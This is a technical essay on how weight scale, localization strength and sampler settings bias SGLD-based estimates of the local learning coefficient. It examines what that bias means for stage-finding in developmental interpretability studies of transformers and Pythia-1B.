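Let u be the excess loss, meaning the loss at some weight setting minus the loss at the trained weights. Near the trained weights, the volume with excess loss below u grows like u^λ, where λ is the LLC, so the density of settings at excess loss u is proportional to u^(λ−1). Now weight each setting by e^(−nβu), where n is the number of training examples and β is an inverse temperature (not weight decay, as in earlier formulas). The average excess loss is then

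∫ u · u^(λ−1) e^(−nβu) du / ∫ u^(λ−1) e^(−nβu) du = λ/(nβ)

and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. Lau and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Define a distribution around the trained weights w\*, with density proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²). Here Lₙ is the training loss. The first term is a tempered posterior, which favours low loss. The second is a Gaussian pull toward w\* with localization strength γ, and it replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC.
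2. Draw weights from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at w\*, repeat w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε ξ. Here Lₘ is the loss on a minibatch, ξ is Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every weight, and ε now stands for the sampler's step size.
3. Discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, and compute λ̂ = nβ(average loss − Lₙ(w\*)).

Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature β to 1/log n. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, proved that at this temperature the average loss matches the free energy to leading order. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator with the Gaussian pull recovers the LLC under certain conditions on the pull's strength, γ, but they leave those conditions to future work.

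Their main test used deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and for which the lowest LLC among the optimal solutions is known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. But these networks have no normalization layers, and their weights came from a standard normal distribution, so a typical weight had a size of about 1.

### Which settings depend on the scale of the weights

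The step size ε, the localization strength γ and the equal noise in all directions are defined in raw weight coordinates. For scale-invariant weights, we can calculate exactly how they would have to change when the weights are rescaled.

If we multiply w\* by α, the gradient at corresponding points becomes α times smaller. If we also replace γ by γ/α² and ε by α²ε, every term in the SGLD update becomes α times larger, so the new chain is α times the old one at every step. The two chains therefore visit the same functions and give the same estimate. With batch normalization, this holds only if the sampler computes means and variances from the current batch, because the stored values would break the symmetry.

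If the settings stay fixed instead, multiplying the weights by α has the same effect as keeping the original weights but multiplying γ by α² and dividing ε by α². Making the weights ten times longer therefore effectively makes the pull 100 times stronger and the steps 100 times smaller.

### The quadratic case

The effect of γ is easiest to see when the loss is quadratic around w\*, with curvatures μᵢ along its principal directions. The sampling distribution is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(nβμᵢ + γ) in direction i. The average excess loss from that direction is half the curvature times this variance. Multiplying by nβ and summing gives

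λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ/(nβμᵢ + γ)

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the same formula. A direction adds almost ½ to the estimate if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if far below. In the exact LLC, every curved direction adds ½, however small its curvature.

On the toy loss at (ρ, 0), the curvatures are 0 and 1/ρ², so

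λ̂ = ½ / (1 + γρ²/(nβ))

The table gives this value for nβ = 1000, which corresponds to about 9,100 training examples at β = 1/log n. The exact LLC is 0.5 in every row.

| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 100 | γ = 100/ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.263 | 0.455 |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.455 |

With γ = 100, the estimate falls by a factor of ten although the function is the same in every row. Making γ proportional to 1/ρ² keeps the estimate the same at every ρ, though still below 0.5 because the pull suppresses part of the spread. These numbers come from a derivation, not from a published experiment, and assume that the sampler has converged. The toy loss is not exactly quadratic, but integrating over its true distribution changes the values for γ = 100 by less than 0.001.

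The drift disappears as the dataset grows, since nβ = n/log n grows without limit, but removing it takes far more data when the weights are longer. With γ = 100, the estimate comes within 1% of the exact value at about 115,000 examples for ρ = 1 and at about 16 million for ρ = 10.

In a large network, curvatures can spread over many orders of magnitude, so there may be no clear gap between directions that contribute to the estimate and those that don't. Ji and colleagues found that in the language model Pythia-1B, the quadratic estimate grew roughly as the 0.6 power of nβ/γ over a hundredfold range of that ratio. For a scale-invariant group with such a spectrum, multiplying its weights by 10 would lower the estimate by a factor of about 16.

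### Why the pull can't simply go

Without γ, the density in the toy example is constant along the ray. Its total mass includes the integral of r dr over all radii r, which is infinite, so there is no probability distribution to sample from. The same is true of any scale-invariant group of weights.

The sampler would also drift outward. The loss gradient is orthogonal to w, so it can't offset the growth in length that noise causes. For d scale-invariant weights, noise adds εd to ‖w‖² per step on average. On the toy loss with ε = 0.001, a chain that starts at ρ = 1 has an average squared length of at least 9 after 4,000 steps.

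The directions of the weights do have a proper distribution, because the circle (or, with more weights, the sphere) is finite. One could therefore sample directions and ignore the length. In a real network, the sampler would still need a pull toward the trained weights, measured by angle instead of distance, because without it the sampler could move to a different solution.

The pull is also weak relative to the typical size of the weights. In flat directions, a converged sampler moves each weight by about 1/√γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 100. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a common initialization gives weights of about 0.03, so the sampler would move them by about three times their size. Ji and colleagues report displacements of several times the typical weight under standard settings.

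### Step size and chain length

With exact sampling, only γ would matter. A real chain takes steps of finite size and stops after a finite number of them, so the step size affects the estimate too. For a direction of curvature μ, let κ = nβμ + γ. As long as εκ is below 4, the chain settles at a variance of

1/[κ(1 − εκ/4)]

Large steps therefore inflate the estimate. On the toy loss with nβ = 1000, γ = 100 and step size ε = 0.001, the estimate is 0.63 at ρ = 1 instead of 0.455. At ρ = 10, the same step size barely changes the estimate, which is 0.047.

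Small steps have the opposite effect, because the variance takes a few times 1/(εκ) steps to settle and the estimate is too low until then. In a nearly flat direction, T steps produce a variance of at most about εT, as if γ were at least 1/(εT). A chain's limited length can therefore keep it localized even when γ is tiny.

Published settings differ enough for this to matter. For attention heads, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used nβ = 30, γ = 200 and ε = 0.001, with 200 draws per chain and no burn-in. For transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also used nβ = 30, but with γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00005, and discarded the first 2,500 of 4,000 steps. For the image classifier ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used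 γ = 1 and ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, and kept the last tenth of 3,000 steps. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600.

The table shows the results of these settings for the toy loss in the quadratic approximation. The last two columns account for chain length with a finite-chain calculation similar to one by Ji and colleagues, assuming one draw per step.

| Settings from | Converged, ρ = 1 | Converged, ρ = 10 | Actual length, ρ = 1 | Actual length, ρ = 10 |
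|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 0.065 | 0.0007 | 0.068 | 0.0008 |
| In-context regression | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.024 |
| ResNet18 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.464 | 0.013 |

The weights in these networks don't have lengths of 1 or 10, so the table does not correct the published estimates, but it does show that a small γ does little to protect an estimate from rescaling. With the ResNet18 settings, rescaling would hardly change the estimate from a converged sampler, but 3,000 steps are too few to converge at ρ = 10. Here 1/(εT) is about 1,700, so the limited chain length localizes the sampler far more strongly than γ = 1 does.

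The usual checks catch only some of these errors. Lau and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps until the loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow upward slope can indicate a serious underestimate. They also monitor an acceptance probability, which measures the numerical error of each step, and aim for 0.9 to 0.95. (A low acceptance probability calls for smaller steps and a high one for larger steps, but their guide reverses the two.) *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* instead looks for a plateau, a range of step sizes where the estimate stays constant. A plateau is good evidence that the sampler has converged to its target distribution. But that distribution includes the pull, so on the toy loss with nβ = 1000, γ = 100 and ρ = 10, the plateau is at 0.045.

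### Longer weights or simpler solutions?

Lau and colleagues used their ResNet18 settings to compare training methods on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were all associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. They kept the sampler's settings fixed within each set of runs so that the estimates would be comparable.

A standard ResNet18 has batch normalization after its convolutions, so equal raw settings can differ relative to the size of the weights. Plain SGD without weight decay lengthens scale-invariant weights, and a higher learning rate lengthens them faster. The learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, a factor of 40. If the gradients at norm 1 were equally large in all runs and the initial norm no longer mattered, the longest weights would be about 6 times as long as the shortest, and the loss around them would have 1/40 of the curvature.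 That alone would lower the estimate, even between runs that found the same function. The runs found different functions, since their test accuracies differed, but separating the two effects on the estimate requires the norms.

When Lau and colleagues added an L2 penalty to the training loss, stronger penalties also went with lower estimates. This seems to conflict with norm being the only influence, since the penalty shortens the weights, which should then raise the estimate. However, they left the penalty out of the loss they sampled. A network trained with the penalty generally isn't at a minimum of the loss without it, so the sampler can find lower loss nearby, which also lowers the estimate. Repeating the comparison with all scale-invariant weights rescaled to a common norm would remove norm as a confounder with little extra work.

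### The published rescaling test

Lau and colleagues tested whether their estimator is invariant to one symmetry. In small ReLU networks, they divided one layer's weights and biases by α and multiplied the next layer's weights by α. The estimate stayed constant, up to statistical error, as α varied over eight orders of magnitude.

Ordinary SGLD would have needed prohibitively small steps at the extreme values of α, so they added a preconditioner, a matrix that gives each weight its own step size. They set its entries by hand from the known α, and note that in practice these would have to be learned. They also computed the average loss on the full dataset instead of minibatches. They note that they did not test invariance in general.

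The appendix leaves some of the method unclear. A layer divided by α needs steps α² times smaller, but the printed preconditioner makes them α² times larger. The printed update also applies the preconditioner to the gradient but not to the noise, so it would sample a different distribution. These are probably misprints, since a sampler following the printed formulas would not give a constant estimate.

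The missing value of γ matters more. At one end of the range, at least one layer must be 10,000 times its original size, so a correct preconditioner multiplies that layer's step size by 10⁸. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵ for another small ReLU network. With those values, each step would multiply the displacement of a weight in the enlarged layer from w\* by about −500, and the chain would diverge. The test must therefore have used a much smaller γ, used much smaller steps, or rescaled the pull toward w\* along with the weights.

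The test shows that the estimate can be constant when someone who knows α adjusts the sampler to match, but not that the standard estimator gives the same answer for two equivalent networks of unknown scale. It also covers only ReLU rescaling, and Chun's one test with scale-invariant weights was too noisy to show whether the same holds for them.

### Samplers that adapt their steps

RMSProp, originally a training method, is an existing preconditioner that learns the step sizes. It divides each weight's step size by the root mean square of that weight's recent gradients. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD with plain SGLD and three other samplers on deep linear networks, at optimal weights where the exact LLC is known. Each estimate used the last 10% of 50,000 steps, with γ = 1.

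In the larger networks, with 1 to 100 million weights, RMSProp and a similar method based on Adam were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They were also better at ranking solutions by LLC, and in most applications the ranking matters more than the absolute value. For plain SGLD on networks with 10 million weights, many chains diverged at step sizes where the average error was close to zero. On an attention head of a small language model, RMSProp gave consistent LLC curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. RMSProp also failed visibly when its steps were too large, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

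Hitchcock and Hoogland compared estimates at typical optimal solutions and at the most degenerate ones, on networks with up to about 10,000 weights. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers, RMSProp and Adam, gave estimates that were systematically too high at typical solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain. A difference between the estimates for two solutions could therefore partly reflect the sampler.

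The benchmark provides little evidence about rescaling. Hitchcock and Hoogland list the symmetries of batch and layer normalization among the causes of degeneracy, but they test deep linear networks, which have no normalization layers. They did vary the weights along orbits, using random matrices with stretching factors between 0.61 and 1.65. They kept this range narrow for numerical stability, so they did not test anything close to a tenfold rescaling.

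RMSProp's formula implies that it only partly corrects for rescaling. Multiplying scale-invariant weights by α divides their gradients by α, so RMSProp makes the step size α times larger, but a full correction would make it α² times larger. For weights that are ten times longer, plain SGLD's steps are effectively 100 times too small, and RMSProp's are 10 times too small. This partial correction fades once the gradients are smaller than the constant that RMSProp adds to avoid division by zero.

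Improving the sampler's steps with a preconditioner also leaves the target distribution unchanged. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode, the pull toward w\* is still γ(w − w\*) in raw coordinates, and the preconditioner only changes how quickly the chain moves under it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the same combination for transformer language models. On the toy loss with nβ = 1000 and γ = 100, a perfectly converged RMSProp sampler would still estimate the coefficient as 0.455 at ρ = 1 and 0.045 at ρ = 10.

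We can't use convergence theory to decide which sampler to trust, because standard proofs assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate everywhere. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption far from the origin. Scale-invariant losses also violate it, but near the origin, where the curvature grows as 1/‖w‖².

### Measuring displacement in units of the weights

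A change of coordinates corrects the pull, the step size and the noise together. The sampler runs on v, where w = w\* + σv and σ is the root mean square of the weights in a group. Changing a coordinate of v by 1 then moves the corresponding weight by the typical size of the weights in its group. In raw coordinates, this amounts to dividing γ by σ² and multiplying ε by σ², as scale invariance requires. On the toy loss, the estimate no longer depends on ρ, whether or not the chain has converged. The method doesn't require knowing α, because σ is computed from the weights.

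Ji and colleagues use units of this kind, with one σ per weight tensor. But they take σ from the final checkpoint and use it throughout training, so a given displacement is always the same change in the weights. As scale-invariant weights grow, the same change in the weights changes the function less. If a group of weights grew from length 1 to length 3 without changing direction, the estimate would therefore still fall, as it does with a fixed γ. Taking σ from the current checkpoint removes this effect, but Ji and colleagues did so only as a control for a few components.

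The groups have to match the free scales, so batch normalization needs one σ per row and the other normalization layers need one per matrix. As with adaptive sharpness, a separate σ for every weight would freeze the weights that are zero, and no choice of σ handles the matrix symmetries of attention.

### An estimator based on the variance of the loss

All of these methods subtract the loss at w\*, which causes trouble in the middle of training, when w\* isn't a minimum. The sampler may then find lower loss than at its starting point, and λ̂ can be negative. The variance of the loss offers a way around this. Under the weighting e^(−nβu), the excess loss has variance λ/(nβ)², so

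λ̂ = (nβ)² · Var(L)

and adding a constant to the loss makes no difference. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, credits this estimator to Imai and adapts it to minibatches. Different minibatches give different losses at the same weights, and this noise inflates the variance. Cai's method evaluates the loss at each sampled weight setting on several fresh minibatches, estimates the noise from their spread and subtracts it. The result is an unbiased estimate of the loss variance along the path that the sampler took, whether or not the sampler had converged.

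In five training runs of small fully connected networks on MNIST, the corrected estimate fell until the middle of training and then rose. The uncorrected estimate kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100. At epoch 40, minibatch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance.

The correction does nothing about the scale of the weights. Cai's sampler uses the same Gaussian pull, written with a radius h, where γ = 1/h². In the quadratic case, each direction adds

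½ · [nβμᵢ/(nβμᵢ + γ)]²

to the variance estimate. This is the earlier formula with the fraction squared, so the estimate drifts faster. On the toy loss with nβ = 1000 and γ = 100, it is 0.413 at ρ = 1, 0.139 at ρ = 3 and 0.004 at ρ = 10.

Cai shows that the radius h matters even without curvature. For a linear loss with gradient g, the usual estimator gives −(nβ)²h²‖g‖², and the variance estimator gives the same number with a plus sign. Away from a minimum, a positive variance estimate may therefore reflect slope rather than complexity. Rescaling scale-invariant weights by α divides ‖g‖² by α², so it also divides both estimates by α² unless h scales with the weights.

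Cai repeated the MNIST measurements at four radii, and the early drop and late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of run and radius. The shape of the curve is therefore fairly robust to the choice of h. But each curve used one radius for the whole run, so the results don't rule out an effect of changing weight norms. If the weights of a normalized network grow during training, a fixed h shrinks relative to them. Testing for this effect would require scaling h with the weight norm at each checkpoint and checking whether the curve keeps its shape.

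## Complexity curves in developmental interpretability

The result of interest in Cai's MNIST runs was the shape of a curve over training rather than any single estimate. Developmental interpretability relies on such curves. Researchers save checkpoints during training, estimate the LLC at each one and look for places where the curve levels off or turns. They use these places to divide training into stages, then investigate what the network learned in each. The method is appealing because researchers don't need to know in advance what to look for, as they would with a progress measure built around a particular mechanism.

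Two checkpoints usually differ both in the function they compute and in the size of their weights. If the sampler's settings stay the same throughout training, either difference can change the complexity estimate.

### Stages in two small transformers

The main study of this kind is Hoogland, Wang and colleagues' *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They trained two transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3.4 million weights, trained for 50,000 steps on ordinary text. The other had about 52,000 weights and was trained for 500,000 steps to learn linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contained up to eight examples of a new linear function of four variables.

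To find the stages, Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve and compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. They place a boundary where this slope is zero, or where it is locally closest to zero and below a chosen threshold. They note that the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the threshold and the use of a logarithmic scale. Once these are chosen, the division into stages is automatic.

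They found five stages for each network and compared them with separate measurements of behaviour and internal structure.

| Network | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| | 900–6,500 | Starts to use positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
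| | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and look at what followed it |
| | 17,000–50,000 | None found |
| Regression model | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict zero, the best guess without examples |
| | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| | 126,000–320,000 | Continues to get worse on such inputs |
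| | 320,000–500,000 | None found |

The LLC estimate fell in the third stage of the language model's training and in the third and fourth stages of the regression model's. Hoogland and colleagues interpret a fall as the network becoming simpler, but say that no current theory of training explains such a fall. They compare the network in training to a Bayesian learner that moves to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC as it sees more data, so their analogy mainly predicts increases.

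The stages recurred when Hoogland and colleagues repeated training with five random seeds. All five language models had the first four stages, and three had extra boundaries late in training. All five regression models had the same five stages. A one-layer language model also finished learning to predict from the current token at step 900, but this was its second boundary, because its estimate had already started falling at step 400. They did not closely investigate why it turned at that earlier step.

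Repeating the training doesn't rule out an effect of weight size, because the weights probably grow in a similar way in every run. The sampler's settings didn't compensate for such growth, because Hoogland and colleagues kept them the same for all checkpoints of a network. For the language model, they used 20 chains of 200 steps, with a step size of 0.001, nβ of about 22 and a localization strength γ reported as 100 in the text and 200 in a table. For the regression model, they used 10 chains of 5,000 steps, discarded the first 1,000, and set the step size to 0.0003 and both nβ and γ to about 67.

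In flat directions, a converged sampler with these settings moves each weight by about 1/√γ, which is 0.07 to 0.10 in the language model and 0.12 in the regression model. With a common initialization, weights in layers of these widths start at a typical size of 0.06 in the language model and 0.125 in the regression model. The sampler would therefore move them by roughly their initial size or more, which is far for a measure that is supposed to be local.

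### Did the weights grow?

Hoogland and colleagues plot the weight norm and its slope next to the LLC curve, but they don't test whether changes in the norm explain any of the boundaries. Both networks place layer normalization before each block, so individual matrices are generally not scale-invariant. In the regression model, however, the token embeddings, the positional embeddings and everything else that writes into the residual stream are jointly scale-invariant. The compensating rescalings of a pre-norm transformer also apply.

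The regression model is more likely to be affected than the language model. Hoogland and colleagues trained it without weight decay, and its learning rate rose steadily for the first 250,000 steps. These conditions favour growing norms, and the LLC estimate was falling for most of this period. They trained the language model with weight decay and a constant learning rate.

The curvature of the loss is some evidence that changes in weight norms alone don't explain the changes in the LLC estimate. Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in the regression model. If scale-invariant weights all grew by a common factor, both their curvature and their LLC estimate would fall. But from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the estimate was still rising, and from about step 120,000 the curvature rose while the estimate was falling. A single scale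 factor can't produce this. Separate factors for different groups of weights still could, because a few steep directions dominate the trace, while many shallower ones can contribute to the estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues present the opposite movements as an advantage of the LLC, since the Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries. The comparison shows that the LLC estimate contains information that the two Hessian measures lack. But neither Hessian measure was corrected for the size of the weights, so the comparison doesn't show how either curve would look after that correction.

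### When normalization gains go to zero

The regression model's weights changed most clearly in the normalization layers. In the third and fourth stages, many of the learned gains in the final layer normalization went to zero, as did many weights of the output matrix after it. The model's prediction came to depend on only a handful of the 64 channels in the residual stream. In the fourth stage, the collapse spread to earlier normalization layers, especially the one before the first attention block. The collapse happened without weight decay or dropout.

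Movement along a symmetry orbit can't fully explain this change, because the symmetry multiplies a channel's gain by α and divides the weight that reads the channel by α, and so can't shrink both. Hoogland and colleagues also plot the product of the two, which the symmetry leaves unchanged.

They conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC estimate, because the output becomes insensitive to many weights. A small calculation suggests that the estimate can fall for this reason even if the exact LLC doesn't. A channel whose normalized value z has variance 1, with gain g and output weight u, contributes ugz to the prediction. If the best contribution is cz, the excess loss is (ug − c)².

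- For c = 1, at u = g = 1, the loss is flat along one direction and quadratic across it, so the exact LLC is 1/2.
- For c = 0, at u = g = 0, the loss is u²g², whose exact LLC is also 1/2, with multiplicity 2.

With nβ and γ both at 67, a converged sampler would give an estimate of about 0.40 in the first case and 0.015 in the second. The estimate falls by a factor of more than 25 when this channel collapses, although the exponent stays the same. When u and g are both near zero, small changes in them barely change their product, so the loss hardly rises in the region the sampler explores.

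Other changes could also lower the exact LLC. Towards the end of the second stage, one of the token embedding's five singular values fell nearly to zero, and several attention heads developed attention patterns that hardly depended on the input. A lower rank can reduce the LLC considerably, as the exact values for an attention head showed. Hoogland and colleagues note that their arguments require weights to become exactly zero, which they don't expect in practice. They also note that they have not established a causal link between degeneracy and structure.

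### How a slowdown can look like a simplification

Growing weights can also change the direction of an LLC curve. Suppose we estimate the LLC of a scale-invariant group with fixed settings, and let ρ be the norm of its weights. In Pythia-1B, the quadratic estimate grew as the 0.6 power of nβ/γ. With a spectrum like that, the estimate is proportional to

C(t) · ρ(t)^(−1.2)

where C(t) is what the estimate would be at training step t if we first rescaled the weights to norm 1. Plain SGD without weight decay makes ρ grow roughly as t^(1/4) if the gradients at norm 1 stay equally large. The second factor then falls as t^(−0.3), and the measured curve levels off when C is still growing as t^0.3, or by 23% with every doubling of t.

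For example, let the complexity C grow as t^0.5 until step 10,000 and as t^0.2 afterwards. The measured estimate rises as t^0.2 and then falls as t^(−0.1). The curve turns at the right step, but a reader would conclude that the network began to simplify, when its complexity was only growing more slowly.

A boundary can also appear without any such change. If C grows steadily and the learning rate suddenly increases, the norm can start to grow faster, and that alone can turn the curve. Both examples are constructed, but they suggest that a correction matters most for the stages with falling estimates.

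### A test case with batch normalization

The ResNet18 experiments by Lau and colleagues allow a rough check of this confound. LLC estimates were lower with higher learning rates and with stronger L2 penalties, and the sampler settings were not adjusted for the size of the weights.

Norms could explain the result for the learning rate but predict the opposite for the penalty. With an L2 penalty, scale-invariant weights settle at a norm whose fourth power is proportional to the learning rate divided by the strength of the penalty. If two runs find the same function, the following should happen to their estimates, again assuming the 0.6 power from Pythia-1B:

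| Change in training | Norm | Raw curvature | Predicted estimate | Observed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate times 4 | 1.41 times longer | Halved | About a third lower | Lower |
| L2 penalty times 4 | 1.41 times shorter | Doubled | About half higher | Lower |

This is reasoning, not a result from the paper. The learning-rate prediction also assumes a penalty, because the norm has no such equilibrium without one. The penalty result suggests that something other than the norm affected those runs, either a real difference in complexity or the sampler finding lower loss nearby.

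Recording the norm of each filter would show how large the effect is. Raising the learning rate and the penalty by the same factor from run to run would also help, because it leaves the equilibrium norm unchanged if the gradients at norm 1 stay the same. If the LLC estimate still fell across these runs, the norms would not be the reason.

Nobody knows the exact LLC of a ResNet18, so we can't check the estimates against it, and Lau and colleagues use only relative values. They argue that the estimates are informative because they could distinguish solutions that training loss could not, since the loss reached zero in most runs. But the weight norm could probably distinguish many of these solutions too, so this isn't enough to show that the estimates measure complexity.

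### From whole networks to single heads

An LLC curve for a whole network can't show where in the network a change happened. A refined LLC narrows down the location by varying only some of the weights, such as those of one attention head, and freezing the rest. The loss can also be computed on a particular kind of data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* introduced this approach, and Ji and colleagues credit it with separating the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms were already known.

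When the other weights are frozen, the volume exponent is still exactly invariant under a symmetry that rescales whole matrices, because the symmetry moves the frozen matrices to new values and the free ones to match. The estimate of the exponent still depends on scale, and this now also affects comparisons between heads at a single checkpoint.

A model with one query weight q, one key weight k and loss ½(qk − 1)² has curvature q² + k² at its minima. With the settings that the refined-LLC paper used for attention heads, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the quadratic estimate of the LLC is 0.115 at q = k = 1 and 0.289 at q = 3, k = 1/3. Both weight settings compute the same product and have the same exact LLC, 1/2. Two heads with the same role could therefore get different estimates because the query and key matrices are less evenly balanced in one of them.

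According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have since applied LLC estimates and related methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. In models this large, it is harder to check whether a curve corresponds to anything inside the network, because the mechanisms are mostly unknown.

### A known mechanism in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues address this by first identifying a mechanism without using geometry. The model's task is to complete strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open. Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, ranks the correct closing bracket first among all tokens in about 60% of cases. By removing and replacing the outputs of individual components, they found 26 attention heads and feed-forward layers that carry out the task. They then measured the loss around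 all of the model's 144 components at 154 checkpoints.

They also measured how far the usual sampler moves the weights. With the standard settings of γ = 100 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, the sampler moved a typical weight by about three times the root mean square of its matrix in 160 steps. A step size of 10⁻⁴ raised this to about seven times. None of the 48 chains at either step size ended inside the region Ji and colleagues had defined, in which the model's predictions stay nearly the same. For the smaller step size and nβ = 636, the median LLC estimate was −172, because the sampler in effect trained the model on the bracket task and found lower loss than at the checkpoint.

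Stronger localization doesn't solve the problem. To keep the displacement at 5% of a typical weight, γ would have to be about 700,000, and at that strength the loss has almost no influence on where the sampler goes.

In a separate sweep over all checkpoints, Ji and colleagues used a much weaker pull and a much lower nβ of 1.77. For the full model at the last checkpoint, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats during sampling. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampled networks had lost nearly everything the model had learned.

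If sampling always ends near the same high loss, the LLC estimate is roughly nβ times the difference between that loss and the checkpoint's own loss, so the LLC curve is roughly the training loss curve turned upside down. On the task with four bracket types, the correlation between the full-model estimate and the negative of the loss was 0.991 across checkpoints, though the relationship was much weaker after step 2,000.

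The estimates for single components reflected more than the loss, but the size of the weights mattered. Ji and colleagues compared each component's estimates with how well a linear probe could read the distance to the last open bracket from the model's second layer. With controls for the training step and the loss, the median rank correlation was 0.605. Also controlling for the size of the component's weights lowered it to 0.456, and to 0.237 on the task with two bracket types. With the same controls, the correlation for changes between adjacent checkpoints was only 0.02. The estimates and the probe's performance therefore followed similar slow trends, but there is almost no evidence that they changed at the same moments, which a claim about stages requires.

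### The same curve in two units

To avoid these problems, Ji and colleagues measure the loss in a small region around each checkpoint, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the model with altered weights. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. With this loss, every checkpoint is an exact minimum, even in the middle of training, and the Hessian there equals the Fisher information matrix. Their main quantity, which they call the Fisher trace, is half the trace of this matrix for one component.

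Their main results express displacements in units of each tensor's typical weight at the final checkpoint. In these fixed units, the Fisher trace fell by a median factor of 9.4 across all components during training, then rose again late in training. For seven components, they repeated the measurement in units taken from the current checkpoint. The table shows both versions, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

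| Component | Fixed units, step 0 | Fixed, step 8,000 | Current units, step 0 | Current, step 8,000 | Both, final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, feed-forward | 5.894 | 0.114 | 0.357 | 0.088 | 0.191 |
| Layer 0, head 0 | 0.167 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| Layer 0, head 2 | 0.173 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | 2.801 | 0.204 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.506 |
| Layer 7, head 4 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.050 |
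| Layer 11, feed-forward | 1.072 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.161 |
| Layer 14, head 1 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.050 |

In fixed units, the Fisher trace ends lower than it started for five of the seven components and about where it started for the other two. In current units, it ends higher for six of the seven. The early fall depends almost entirely on the units. Between step 0 and step 8,000, all seven values fall in fixed units, but only the first clearly falls in current units. The late rise is more robust, because it appears for all seven components in both units.

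If all tensors in a component grew by the same factor, the ratio of the two values at a checkpoint would be the square of the remaining growth factor. For the feed-forward layer in layer 11, the ratio at step 0 is 38, which would mean its weights grew about sixfold. Its curvature fell by a factor of 6.7 in fixed units but rose by a factor of 5.8 relative to the size of the weights.

Ji and colleagues prefer fixed units, but only current units cancel a factor on a whole matrix when a change elsewhere compensates for it. Their software folds the gains of each normalization layer into the matrix that follows, so an exchange of scale between the two doesn't affect the result in either kind of unit. Some of the growth in Pythia-1B probably changes the function the network computes, since the normalization comes before the weights. Current units therefore remove the arbitrary part of the scale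 but may also hide some changes to the function.

### Does the geometry follow the mechanism?

At the final checkpoint, the two conventions agreed, and components with higher LLC estimates tended to matter more for the task. Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. This effect had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a carefully localized LLC estimate across all components, but only 0.16 for brackets in natural text. When they allowed every weight the same absolute displacement instead of a relative one, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The overall size of the displacements also differed, so the switch to absolute displacement may not be the only cause of the improvement, but this is another case where a scale-dependent estimate did better than one that corrects for scale.

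Stages depend on changes over training, and the evidence for these is weaker. Ji and colleagues correlated changes in a component's Fisher trace between adjacent checkpoints with changes in the effect of removing that component, controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and it was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own effect with the median effect of all components. Most of the correlation therefore reflected a trend common to the whole model rather than what a particular component was doing.

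The late rise in the Fisher trace is also hard to attribute to a component because it came almost entirely from earlier layers, which determine the component's input. Ji and colleagues found this by combining weights from neighbouring checkpoints. They also found that the component's own weights would have lowered the trace. A refined curve can therefore rise without any new structure in the component it describes.

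Fisher traces are also harder to interpret for groups of components. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so at some checkpoints removing all of them had a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the individual effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together.

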